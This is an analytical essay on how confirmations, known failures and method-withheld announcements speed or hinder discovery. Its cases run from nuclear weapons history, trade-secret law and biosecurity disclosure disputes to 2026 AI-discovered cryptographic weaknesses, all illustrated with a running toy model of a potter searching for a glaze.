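Billaud and Journé describe the tip as a "reciprocal validation", since Carayol's paper showed that the source was serious and the source showed that Carayol was right. For a numerical example, suppose the potter knows that one of her ten approaches works, gives copper a 40 per cent chance, and divides the rest equally among the other nine. A stranger offers to name the right one. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he is lying, and that a liar would pick from the ten at random. If he names copper, the chance that he is honest rises to 80 per cent, because a liar would have picked her favourite only one time in ten. The chance that copper works rises to 88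 per cent. If he names any other approach, she trusts him less than before and gives that approach only a 44 per cent chance. The stranger's word is therefore more convincing when it agrees with an idea she already favours.

Billaud estimates that the tip saved France only one or two months, because Carayol's design was already on the test schedule. He expects that calculations would soon have exposed the weaknesses of Dagens's designs. But the programme had left Carayol's paper almost untouched for five months, so it might have taken longer to choose correctly without the tip. Billaud also had a personal interest in a low estimate, because a small British contribution leaves more credit for him and his colleagues. His superiors had removed him from Limeil under political pressure for results. He was not at the meeting on 19 September and relies on what Viard told him.

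In 1996 the magazine Le Nouvel Observateur reported that France had stolen the secret, but Billaud maintains that the British source approached the French first. Robert Dautray, a physicist whom the government brought into the programme in 1967, claimed in his memoirs to be the father of the French hydrogen bomb. Billaud and Journé give that title to Carayol and write that Dautray contributed little to the decisive steps. They add that he may have stayed in contact with Cook after September, in which case France may have received more than one confirmation.

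Cook's motive is also uncertain. Billaud and Journé have almost no doubt that he acted with his government's approval, to help Britain bargain for entry to the Common Market, but their evidence is what French participants told Billaud. If that was the plan, it failed. Craig, in *The United Kingdom, an Integrating Europe, and the NPT Negotiations*, describes de Gaulle's forceful rejection of Britain's application at about that time.

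### When a confirmation adds nothing

The value of Cook's information depended on when it arrived. Before April 1967 the French had no design to compare it with. Billaud and Journé write that the French would then have had difficulty understanding it and might have suspected a trick. Between April and September the French had the design but were not working on it, so a confirmation might have saved several months. By 19 September they had decided to test the design.

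The potter would face the same two limits. If copper is not on her list, the merchant will answer no to everything she suggests. He could volunteer the word "copper", but that would give her a new idea rather than confirm one of her own, and she would still need to know enough about copper to use it.

If copper is first on her list, his yes saves her no firings, because she would have found the glaze on her first try anyway. If it is tenth, his yes saves nine. If the right approach is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, his yes saves 4.5 firings on average. Even a yes about the first approach can help if she was too doubtful to start, or if she would have tried several approaches at once to save time, as the French planned to do.

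Confirmation that an idea works also matters less when the searcher can easily test it. Cocks could check his method on paper, so confirmation from someone who had already found it would have saved him very little effort. The French needed eleven months to prepare their first test of Carayol's design, so they had more reason to want to know in advance that it would work.

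## Negative results and knowledge of dead ends

A searcher can also save work by learning which approaches fail, and Goldschmidt counted this among the benefits of the Smyth Report. But failures are harder to interpret than successes. A potter who makes one good pot knows that the approach works, but a pot can crack for reasons unrelated to the approach.

### Four reasons to give up on ash

Suppose every potter in town has given up on ash glazes. A merchant reports this as "ash doesn't work", but the potters could have given up for several reasons.

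| What happened | Name | Could an ash glaze work? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody showed that ash cracks in every mixture and every firing | True failure | No |
| Somebody fired one ash glaze, in a kiln that was too cool | Failure of one attempt | Perhaps |
| An ash glaze held, but the clay under it cracked and the potter blamed the glaze | False negative | Yes |
| Nobody ever fired ash, because everyone assumed it was hopeless | Untested belief | Perhaps |

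The potter can know that ash is a dead end only if it is one, because nobody can know something that is false. Dead-end knowledge is also the hardest of the four to establish. One working version is enough to show her that ash works, but to know that it is a dead end she must know that every version fails, or K∀x(if x is a version of ash, then not φ(x)) in the earlier notation. Nobody can fire every version, so firm dead-end knowledge usually requires a theory that explains why they must all fail.

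Treating an unreliable report of failure as conclusive can leave a searcher worse off than hearing nothing. Suppose the potter knows that one of her ten approaches to a red glaze works. She hears that an apprentice tried five of them once each without success. He spoils a good glaze half the time, but her own tests are reliable. The right approach then has a one-in-three chance of being among the apprentice's five. If she rules those five out, her expected profit is 4.3 coins, compared with 6.5 if she had never heard of his attempts. Her best plan is to try the other five first and then return to his, for an expected profit of 7.3 coins.

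### What five known failures are worth

Now suppose the five failures are real. The potter who knows that a solution exists has five approaches left, and the chance that her next try succeeds doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. Her expected cost falls from 5.5 coins to 3. She saves 2.5 coins rather than 5 because, without the news, she would on average have found the glaze before trying all five failed approaches.

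The same news barely helps a potter who thinks there is only a 0.2 chance that any of the ten approaches works. The five failures remove half of that chance, leaving 0.1 for the other five approaches and 0.8 for none. The chance that anything works falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11. The chance that her next try works rises only from 0.020 to 0.022, so she still doesn't start.

In general, if m of N equally likely approaches have failed and the prior chance that one works is p, the chance that the next one works is:

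(p ÷ N) ÷ (1 − pm ÷ N)

If a searcher is certain that a solution exists, p is 1 and the formula becomes 1 ÷ (N − m), which grows quickly as the list shrinks. When p is small, failures hardly change the result, because the searcher takes them mainly as further evidence that nothing works.

| Prior chance that one of the ten works | Chance that any works after five failures | Chance for the next try, before and after | Smallest prize worth searching for, before and after |
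|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.020, 0.022 | 45.5 coins, 43 coins |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.060, 0.086 | 12.2 coins, 9.7 coins |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10, 0.20 | 5.5 coins, 3 coins |

Knowing about dead ends is therefore worth most to someone who already knows that a solution exists. The doubtful potter, whose prize is 12 coins, gains nothing from learning about the five failures alone. Learning that a solution exists is worth 6.5 coins to her, and learning about the failures as well raises that to 9.

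A potter between these extremes may start searching because of the failures. If she initially gives a 0.6 chance that one of the ten approaches works, she would expect to lose slightly by searching them all. Once five have failed, she can expect to gain about a coin by searching the other five. She is less confident that any approach works, but she has fewer to pay for.

### When failures put a searcher off

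In this model the approaches are all equally promising, so a failure never makes the next try less attractive. But failures can deter a searcher who tries her best ideas first, like the earlier potter, who would have quit once her five strong approaches had failed and only weak ones were left. If she hears beforehand that all five fail, she never starts. The news saves her five coins and doesn't reduce her chance of finding the glaze, since she would have quit before trying the weak approaches anyway.

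Failures can also cast doubt on approaches that nobody has tried. Suppose the potter thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that no red glaze can survive a kiln. If one can, each of her ten approaches has a 30 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. Her first try would bring in 1.8 coins on average, so she would start. After hearing that five approaches fail, she puts the chance that a red glaze is possible at only 14 per cent. Her next try would then bring in about 0.5 coins on average, so she does not start, even though an approach she would otherwise have tried might have worked.

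If a potter knows that one of the ten approaches works, she draws the opposite conclusion from the five failures. They raise the chance that any given remaining approach works to 36 per cent, and her next try brings in 4.3 coins on average. Publishing a failure can therefore lead a doubter to give up, but help someone who knows that success is possible to succeed sooner.

### Graphite in Germany and America

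During the Second World War, German and American physicists both needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can continue in ordinary uranium. Their main candidates were heavy water, which was scarce, and graphite, which would work only if it absorbed very few neutrons.

In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his colleague Herbert Anderson measured graphite's absorption of neutrons at Columbia and got an encouraging result. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish it. Fermi thought the request absurd and lost his temper, but Pegram eventually asked him to keep the result secret. By June the group had concluded that graphite and uranium probably offered the easiest way to a chain reaction, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*.

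In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested the purest graphite German industry made in quantity and found that it absorbed too many neutrons. Bothe concluded that carbon could hardly serve as a moderator. The German project concentrated on heavy water and never obtained enough of it.

Historians long treated Bothe's result as a false negative that Fermi's unpublished measurement could have corrected. The historian Spencer Weart wrote in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The Nuclear Museum still describes the German conclusion as an error. Heisenberg encouraged this view in a 1967 interview by blaming the high reading on air between Bothe's graphite blocks.

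Park, Herzele and Koeth reject that story in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They simulated Bothe's experiment with modern data and found that air gaps could not have mattered much. His figure for the absorption was too high mainly because he relied on an inaccurate earlier measurement, which Fermi also used. The graphite did absorb too many neutrons, because it contained an impurity. Bothe had discounted the possibility of an impurity, partly because a colleague had found none in a sample of similar graphite.

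Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the impurity a few months later. The army passed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's finding directly. The army did know of it, and in its review of February 1942 it acknowledged the impurity but still rejected graphite, because its experts thought it practically impossible to make carbon any purer. Good raw material was scarce, and the steel industry needed what there was.

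So Bothe was right that the graphite available to him was unsuitable, but his conclusion did not hold for carbon in general. Park and colleagues cite a 1980 calculation by one of his former students, which showed that a reactor made with that graphite would have had to be much larger than the first American one, too large to be practical. An approach that fails for one researcher may work for another with better materials, so a report of failure is incomplete unless it describes what the researcher had to work with.

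The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. In January 1941, within two weeks of Bothe, Fermi burned a graphite sample to measure the impurities in its ash, and found less than half of what a manufacturer's test had led him to expect. Bothe's results had the same gap. Szilard suspected some of the impurity escaped during burning, but the manufacturer's physicist dismissed this for much the same reasons Bothe did. When Szilard pressed for purer graphite, the company replied that the research would take too long. In February, Szilard thought other moderators looked more promising.

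The Americans succeeded because they had better material rather than a better theory. In the winter of 1941–42, two physicists visited a small company in Pennsylvania that had found an unusually pure raw material. The government then gave graphite top priority in war production. If Bothe's report had reached New York a year earlier, the Americans might have abandoned an approach that worked for them.

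Fermi's secret result would probably have helped the Germans less than Weart supposed. Park and colleagues think experimental errors made it too optimistic. Heisenberg had predicted the same value from theory in 1939. Publishing Fermi's result would have supported that prediction and might have led the Germans to look for impurities sooner, but it would not have given them purer graphite.

One piece of evidence points the other way. In 1947 a manager at Siemens, which had made Bothe's graphite, told Heisenberg that the company could have supplied a small amount of a purer kind in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect that the manager meant graphite given a heat treatment that removes other impurities but not the harmful one. This is conjecture, since few of the company's internal records are available.

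Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, agree that Bothe measured correctly and that heavy water was the right choice for Germany. They point out that the only large heavy water plant in the world was in occupied Norway, and that a heavy water reactor would have been smaller and easier to protect from bombs. But they date the army's choice of heavy water to May 1940 and also attribute it to Bothe's measurement, which Park and colleagues date to January 1941. If the army had already chosen in May 1940, his result could only have confirmed the choice.

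The secrecy may have mattered more in the Soviet Union and Britain. Weart notes that Soviet scientists did not at first take carbon seriously as a moderator, and that the British thought it an unlikely choice. We cannot infer from the German shortage of pure graphite what those scientists would have done with Fermi's result.

### The hydrogen bomb concept that failed

Spies can unknowingly pass on a dead end. From 1942 to 1950, Edward Teller and others at Los Alamos worked on a hydrogen bomb concept called the Super, which proved unworkable. Klaus Fuchs attended a secret conference about it in April 1946. He confessed to espionage in January 1950, and the news helped persuade President Truman to order an all-out hydrogen bomb programme.

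Within months, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, his assistant Cornelius Everett and Fermi showed by calculation that the concept was hopeless. For *The H-Bomb* (1990), Hirsch and Mathews obtained a partly declassified history of the programme that Hans Bethe had written for senior officials in 1952. Bethe judged that by the end of 1950 theory had shown "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program" to be wrong. He wrote that if the Soviet Union had relied on what Fuchs supplied, it must have met the same failure, and that Americans could only be happy about the wasted effort.

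Soviet scientists spent years on a version of this concept, which they called the Tube. Atomic Archive's *The Soviets' Two-Stage Thermonuclear Bomb* attributes their knowledge of the American idea to espionage. In *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996), the physicist German Goncharov, who joined the Soviet project in 1952, accepts that spies helped the early work but maintains that Soviet scientists reached many important ideas independently.

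In *The Race Accelerates*, Goncharov reports that the Soviet government formally ordered work on the Tube in February 1950, just before the Americans discovered that their own concept, the Super, would fail. It also ordered work on another design, the Layer Cake. Soviet scientists abandoned the Tube only at the turn of 1953 and 1954, about three years after the Americans had lost faith in the Super. Five groups of theorists contributed to the decision, and two of them played the decisive part in proving by theory that the necessary reaction could not occur, which meant that not every version had to be built and tested.

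The American negative result could have saved them much of that work. Fuchs had given Moscow the idea, but he was arrested before anyone at Los Alamos refuted it. Other scientists were developing the Layer Cake at the same time and tested it successfully in August 1953, so the delay did not set the Soviet programme back a full three years.

It is also uncertain whether earlier news of the failure would have helped the Soviet program. Bethe wrote that the American calculations "would have led nearly every scientist to give up the thermonuclear program altogether". He thought the Americans had found the working design through a series of accidents, and that a similar Soviet discovery would be a remarkable coincidence. In 1950, when nobody knew whether a practical hydrogen bomb was possible, news that the leading idea had failed might well have discouraged Soviet scientists too.

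By 1954 the Soviet scientists had ruled out the Tube, and they increasingly believed that nobody could make the Layer Cake much more powerful. One other kind of design remained, but the theorists expected enormous difficulties with it and had lost their enthusiasm. On 1 March the United States tested a very powerful hydrogen bomb. According to Goncharov, the test made it clear that an effective method existed and that it could not be a development of either the Tube or the Layer Cake. The Soviet scientists then concentrated on the remaining kind of design and found its central idea in March and April.

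The potter's arithmetic shows how strong this inference can be. Suppose she has three equally likely approaches and a 20 per cent chance that one of them works. If two fail, the third has only an 8 per cent chance of working. If she then learns that one of the three does work, she knows it is the third, although nobody has told her anything about that approach.

The same kind of news had a different effect when it came too early. The Americans had tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, before the Soviet Union had ruled out the Tube or tested the Layer Cake. Beria knew that the American test had worked, but he acted on mistaken reports that it involved a device like the Layer Cake and ordered every effort to complete that design.

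Officials can also keep scientists working on a dead end after the scientists have lost hope in it. Andrei Sakharov, a leading Soviet designer, rashly announced a more powerful Layer Cake after the 1953 test, and in November of that year the government ordered its development. The scientists soon saw that the new design held little promise, but the order continued to divert their efforts. The government postponed the test of the design only in July 1955, and it never took place.

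Hirsch and Mathews offer a competing explanation for the Soviet success. They argue that radioactive debris from the 1952 American test probably revealed the essential idea, and Bethe told them that competent Soviet scientists could have worked it out from the debris. But Goncharov quotes a memo that Sakharov and Yakov Zel'dovich, two of the project's leading theorists, wrote in January 1954, more than a year after that test. The memo shows no grasp of the idea, so even if the debris had revealed it to others in the project, these two apparently did not yet know it.

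Goncharov relies mainly on original Soviet documents, but the decisive work in the spring of 1954 moved too fast for anyone to write scientific reports about it. The only document from the period that helps establish who contributed what is a progress report from August. As a participant, Goncharov may also have been inclined to credit his colleagues' reasoning. The January memo shows that they were already working on the right kind of design, so the American test may have helped as much by restoring their confidence as by narrowing their list.

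He also gives a reason to doubt Hirsch and Mathews's view that everything Fuchs supplied was useless. One of the plans from Fuchs included part of the idea that eventually worked. Soviet scientists kept it as a backup and did not analyse it, because a simpler plan seemed good enough. Meanwhile, they spent years on a concept that could not work.

### Failures as trade secrets

Companies also have reasons to hide their failures. Lawyers call knowledge of what does not work "negative know-how". Most US states have based their trade secret laws on a model law, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. The Act's drafters wanted to end "undue uncertainty" about the scope of protection, according to the text published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

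An influential 1939 legal summary required a company to use a trade secret continuously in its business. This gave little protection to knowledge of failures, since companies do not keep using processes that do not work. The Act dropped this requirement, according to the law firm Banner Witcoff. Its definition covers information that is valuable "from a negative viewpoint", such as lengthy and expensive research proving that a certain process will not work.

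The potter's arithmetic supports the idea that such research can be valuable to a competitor. A firm that can buy a rival's working product is like the confident searcher, who gains the most from knowing what has failed. The Act's example is also a process that research has proved will not work. A record of single failed attempts would be worth less, and could mislead a competitor who treated those failures as conclusive.

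The main objection concerns employees who change jobs. Suppose a potter's assistant has watched every ash glaze crack, and then goes to work for another potter. If she advises her new employer to skip ash, she may be using her old employer's secret, but if she keeps quiet, the new workshop will repeat the same mistakes. The trade secret lawyer Charles Tait Graves criticised the doctrine on these grounds in *The Law of Negative Knowledge* (2007).

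The issue arose when Waymo, a self-driving car company, sued Uber for stealing trade secrets. At a hearing in January 2018, Judge William Alsup asked whether an engineer was really supposed to get a lobotomy before going to the next job. The companies settled a few days into the trial, so the jury never decided the case.

Misuse of negative know-how is also hard to prove. A court can examine the pots of someone who copied a rival's glaze, but a potter could have many reasons for never trying ash. Without any protection, however, a competitor could hire one engineer and avoid years of mistakes that somebody else had paid for. A rule that protected detailed records of failed experiments but left employees free to use their general sense of what tends to fail would meet part of the objection, though an experienced engineer may not be able to separate the two.

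### Learning from failed reactions

Scientists mostly publish their successes and leave their failures in notebooks. A computer model trained only on successful reactions therefore has little information about which conditions fail. For *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (2016), Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues searched their laboratory's old notebooks for reactions that had failed to produce crystals of a certain family of materials. They trained a model on these failures and the successes, then used it to choose conditions for reactions with ingredients nobody had tried before. The reactions succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent when experienced chemists chose the conditions.

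The difference of 11 percentage points was between a model and chemists, so it does not measure the value of the failures. It could also reflect the model's ability to combine many measurements at once. Measuring the value of the failures would require comparing models trained with and without them.

In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction* (2025), Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward and penalty, so that a language model that predicts the products of chemical reactions could also learn from failed reactions. In a controlled test, the model performed well with as few as 20 successful reactions, provided it also had at least 40 times as many failed ones.

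Toniato and colleagues' model was trained on 20 successes and at least 800 failures, so a single failure taught it very little. A large collection of failure reports can still be useful even if none of them describes a method that works, which matters when deciding whether to include such reports in a model's training data. But the model did need some successes to learn from.

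## Announcing a result while withholding the method

People who make a dangerous discovery sometimes announce it but withhold the method. This protects the detailed recipe, but it necessarily reveals that the result is possible and often reveals something about the general approach. Whether the compromise makes sense depends on what attackers and defenders each lack.

### The H5N1 dispute

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. In nature the virus rarely spreads from person to person, but it has killed about half the people known to have caught it. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion with a different type of experiment.

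In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that journals publish the general conclusions without the methods or other details that would let someone repeat the work. The board hoped to alert the world to the danger without making the experiments easier to copy. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) summarises this as advice not to publish the papers, which leaves out that the board wanted the main result published.

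Opponents of full publication feared that the genetic sequences would make it much easier for a malicious person to create a damaging strain. Supporters replied that health officials who monitor bird flu need to know which changes in the virus to look for. If they are right, publishing only the conclusion would frighten officials without telling them what to check.

Another objection was that the conclusion alone was hazardous. H5N1 had infected people for years without spreading easily between them, and some virologists doubted that it ever could. Fouchier's talk removed much of that doubt three months before the board gave its advice. Skilled virologists now knew that two teams had achieved such a change. In the search model, this news matters most to an expert held back only by doubt. Someone with less skill would gain more from the methods, so the board's compromise protected better against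 amateurs than against a capable state laboratory.

The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after the scientists revised their papers. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Its main reasons were that the revised papers did not seem to enable immediate misuse and that the details could help with monitoring. It did not base its decision on the argument that the information was already known. Both papers appeared within three months.

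Lewis and colleagues use the case to show that withholding research can hinder people who might misuse it but also make it harder to notice a natural strain that is becoming contagious. They therefore treat nature as one of the "bad actors". They also warn that a public argument about whether to suppress a result draws attention to it and shows malicious people which approaches experts fear most. By the time the board changed its mind, the dispute had been in the news for months.

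### Mousepox, and a toxin that few could check

In 2001, Australian scientists who were trying to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics feared that the paper would help someone make smallpox that vaccines could not stop.

The Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar virus by accident. Publication helps careful scientists avoid that mistake, but malicious readers also learn that such a virus can be made. Another Australian group argued that scientists could have predicted the result, in which case the paper revealed less than its critics feared. Some experts thought the paper had helped by showing that vaccines alone might not be enough, which prompted work on smallpox drugs.

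Lewis and colleagues judge the mousepox result more hazardous because its worst case is a catastrophe for civilisation, and because it supplied a large part of what someone with bad intentions would need. They suggest that disclosure in such cases should meet a higher standard, even when its purpose is to raise the alarm. In general, they consider the most hazardous piece of information to be the one that is hardest to discover. For the potter, that could be the knowledge that a glaze exists, the name of its ingredient or the skill to fire it.

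Their third case shows that announcing a result without its method can spread an alarming conclusion that most scientists cannot check. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they withheld the genetic sequence because no antitoxin was known to work against the toxin. This also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted the claim that existing antitoxins did not work.

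### What silence gives away

Even without an announcement, outsiders can sometimes tell that someone is keeping a secret. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library to see how foreign scientists had responded to his work on fission. He found that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject and concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort.

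Flerov was right about the secrecy, but he could not infer from the silence that a bomb would work. The Americans did not yet know that themselves. He could infer only that capable people thought the problem worth pursuing. His letter may also have mattered less than reports from Soviet spies, which had reached Moscow the previous autumn.

The more surprising a silence is, the more strongly it suggests that someone is withholding a discovery. Suppose a potters' newsletter prints nothing about red glazes for a year. Beforehand, a potter thought there was a 10 per cent chance that someone was keeping a discovery quiet, and that if so, a silent year was 90 per cent likely. If the newsletter usually covers red glazes, so that a silent year would be only 5 per cent likely without a hidden discovery, her estimate that there is one rises to 67 per cent. If the newsletter seldom mentions them, and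 a silent year would be 60 per cent likely anyway, her estimate rises only to 14 per cent.

Observers of AI noticed a similar gap in the autumn of 2026. Companies were publishing many mathematical proofs found with AI, but in October, Birch (2026) pointed out in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that OpenAI's list of papers included none on cryptography. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, described the gap as evidence, but not proof, that AI companies were hiding dangerous results. He also saw a reason for doubt, because proving a famous conjecture confirms an idea that most mathematicians already believe, whereas breaking a code takes a new idea.

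A week later the companies confirmed that they had unpublished findings. But the gap could also have arisen because a company had stopped looking for such results. According to a news report quoted in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using its AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography.

Some agencies try to make their silence uninformative by refusing to confirm or deny anything on a sensitive subject. The CIA did this in the 1970s when a journalist asked for records connected with the Glomar Explorer, a ship built to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. The policy works only if the agency gives the same answer when it has nothing to hide. If it denies wrong guesses and refuses to comment only on correct ones, people can infer from a refusal that the guess was correct.

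This discipline is hard to maintain when rumours cause alarm. In December 2026 someone claimed online that there was a proof that ordinary computers could efficiently solve every problem quantum computers can. Chen flatly denied it, as *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts. The denial may have calmed people, but if a company denies false rumours, its refusal to comment on a later one is more revealing.

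### Warnings that draw attention

A warning can also interest people in a danger they had overlooked, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Lewis and colleagues cite a historical account in which the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons, showed Japan that Western powers thought biological weapons were useful. Japan went on to develop and use them.

The best-known example is a 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, which an American journalist later obtained from a computer in Kabul. Zawahiri wrote of biological and chemical weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He added that the enemy had repeatedly expressed concern about how easily people could make them.

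The memo is unusually direct evidence because Zawahiri, who responded to the warnings, said so in private. But he was also trying to persuade a colleague to start a programme, and the enemy's fear was a good argument for one. The warnings probably changed what al-Qaeda wanted more than what it could do. No one has shown that it ever produced a usable biological weapon. If officials exaggerated how easy such weapons were to make, their warnings may have led the group to waste effort.

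A list of forbidden subjects can work the same way. The report about OpenAI named several of the fields Chen wanted researchers to avoid, and readers could use the list as a guide. This one was not very useful, because the fields included the mathematics behind most widely used public-key cryptography, where any codebreaker would already look.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

Companies often withhold methods for commercial reasons. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The company did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with comparable results on many tests, along with its weights and a paper on its training.

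Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in December 2024 that "it is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works", and that it is much harder to do something new without knowing whether it will work. Many readers took this as a comment on DeepSeek, although he named no company and wrote it before R1 came out. Wiener had made nearly the same claim about the atomic bomb. Altman had a stake in the claim, because it gives most of the credit to whoever goes first.

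The four months between o1 and R1 seem to support him, but knowing that such a model existed is only one possible explanation for the short gap. OpenAI had also announced that it used large-scale reinforcement learning, and that results improved with more training and with more computation per answer. Any customer could check that the model worked. DeepSeek therefore knew the general approach and had strong evidence that it was effective.

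DeepSeek may also have made substantial progress toward a reasoning model before o1 appeared. It had published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in early 2024, and it released a preview of its own reasoning model only about ten weeks after o1, a short time to build one from nothing. After R1 appeared, Chen wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

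A third explanation is that DeepSeek copied from OpenAI's models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on their outputs. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from them. More than one of these explanations could be true, and public evidence does not show how much each contributed. Measuring how much o1's release in September 2024 revealed would require knowing what DeepSeek had already planned to do.

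### The cryptography announcements of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained two cryptographic results in detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other was a new attack on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. According to Birch, HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew their proposal. Full disclosure carried little risk because neither result affected any system in use, so nobody had to replace anything first.

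Later that year, people who knew of unpublished results found it hard to hint at them safely. In November Charles Hoskinson, who had been briefed on a forthcoming Anthropic paper, posted a cryptographic hash of its title so that he could later prove he had known it. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from a text but that is impractical to turn back into the text. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that Michael DeBono used AI models to guess plausible titles until one produced the same hash. The hash had allowed him to check every guess, like the merchant with the potter's list.

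The title named both the mathematical problem and the kind of algorithm that solved it, so it contained approach knowledge. Anthropic published the paper that evening, and the leak did little harm. The result was theoretical and posed no practical threat to cryptography in use.

The existence of the more serious findings became public on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government systems to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which experts expect to withstand quantum computers. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems, but it did not name the systems or describe the discoveries.

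Within hours, Valsorda (2026), who maintains widely used cryptographic software, tried to work out what the agency had left unsaid in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. The NSA had asked operators to look for certain algorithms in their systems. Valsorda noticed that the list implicitly included 256-bit elliptic curves, a popular family, but not larger curves or RSA. He concluded that the smaller curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Because the agency mentioned no advance in quantum computers, he also inferred that the attack ran on ordinary ones.

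Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew a less confident conclusion from the same list. The NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the larger curves and RSA with long keys, so he would have expected the same choices whether or not anyone had found a new attack. If he is right, the list is weak evidence of a new attack, just as a year without news of red glazes is weak evidence for the potter when the newsletter seldom mentions them.

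The head of the internet company Cloudflare then confirmed that his company had been briefed, and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Google and Mozilla announced plans to move away from one of the 256-bit curves, according to Mowshowitz. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him this curve was broken, though he noted that cryptographers use "broken" more broadly than most people do. By 5 December, Cook (2026) observed in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that the rumours had gone from vague to specific within days.

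In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the official US post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and said they would not publish their methods or the exact timelines of their discoveries.

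Withholding the timelines makes sense, because knowing how long a discovery took can help others narrow their search. But the companies still revealed that the weaknesses are mathematical rather than mistakes in software, that current AI can find them, and that two teams did so separately. The two separate successes suggest that a third team could succeed too.

### What defenders can do without the method

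A warning helps defenders only if they can act on it, and they do not always need the method to do so.

| Case | What the announcement would reveal | What it would withhold | What defenders could do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1, under the board's first advice | The virus can become contagious between mammals | Methods and genetic details | Prepare for a pandemic, but not look for the specific changes |
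| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | A new toxin seems to resist antitoxins | The genetic sequence | Very little, and few could check the claim |
| Cryptography, 2026 | Some widely used systems have weaknesses | The methods and exact timelines | Replace the systems |

Cryptography suits this kind of disclosure best, because a replacement without the weakness already exists. An engineer can install it without knowing how the attack works, but she needs to know what to replace, and that information also helps attackers.

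Suppose a locksmith discovers that a simple trick opens one of the eight kinds of lock in her town. If she names the kind, owners need to replace only those locks, but burglars also learn which kind is weak, which is three bits of information. If she names four kinds and says that one of them is weak, burglars gain only one bit, but owners must replace four times as many locks. If she tells everyone to replace every lock, burglars learn only that the trick exists, but this costs the town eight times as much as replacing the weak kind alone. Cloudflare's advice to assume that both families were affected was closer to telling everyone to replace every lock, while Valsorda's reading of the NSA's list was closer to naming the weak kind.

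Vague warnings cause other harms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that people without solid information were panicking, and that a rushed replacement would cost more than a planned one and could bring down important systems. As he understands it, the experts who knew the details had promised secrecy and so could not correct mistaken guesses. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

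The effect of an announcement also depends on how much it speeds up each side. Suppose burglars would discover the trick on their own in 24 months, and an owner plans to replace her lock in 36. She would be exposed for 12 months. An announcement cuts the burglars' search to 12 months, but it also prompts her to replace the lock within 9, so she is never exposed. Her neighbour also planned to replace his lock in 36 months, and even after hurrying he needs 30. He is now exposed for 18 months instead of 12, because the announcement sped up the burglars by 12 months and him by only 6.

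Anthropic and OpenAI reacted quickly, moving the planned replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Some of the NSA's audience may be slower, since Hurst points out that military and intelligence systems may have to keep running for decades. Replacement comes too late to protect messages that an adversary has already recorded, and the news may even encourage adversaries to keep old recordings until they can read them.

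How much attackers gain from the announcement depends on what they already knew. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, the blogger Andy Wang (2026) suspects that the NSA has long known of the weakness, because its 2015 list of approved algorithms left out the smaller curves. This is speculation, and Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information could confirm it. An intelligence agency that already had the attack would still learn from the announcement that its advantage was about to end.

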